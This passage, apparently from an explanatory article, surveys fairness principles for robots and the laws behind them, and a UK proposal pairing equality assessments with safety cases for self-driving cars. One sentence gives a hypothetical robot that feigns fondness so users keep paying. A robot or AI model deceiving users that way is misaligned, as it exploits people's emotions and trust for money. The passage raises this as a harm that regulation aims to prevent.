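| Legal certainty | Makers, users and regulators know their rights and duties | Rule-of-law principles |
| Preventing bias and discrimination | Neither the software nor the robot's body, voice or appearance disadvantages or stereotypes people | Discrimination law, AI Act |
| Preventing exploitation | The robot does not deceive users or take advantage of their weaknesses | Consumer law, AI Act |
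| Transparency and accountability | People can understand important decisions, and someone answers for them | Data protection law, AI Act, Machinery Regulation |

The third dimension adds a concern that comparisons between groups can miss. For example, a robot that pretends to be fond of its users so that they keep paying for it may deceive every group equally. The researchers suggest that a robot could keep a mechanical voice to remind people that it is a machine.

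One definition of fairness for robots is a "responsible and context-aware approach" that aims to prevent harm, reduce inequality and uphold people's rights. Manufacturers still need specific measures and limits, because this definition is too broad to determine whether a particular robot passes. For self-driving cars, a UK government paper proposes a practical way to combine equality and safety law. Companies would submit an equality impact assessment with their safety case, so that the regulator could consider both before allowing the car to drive itself.
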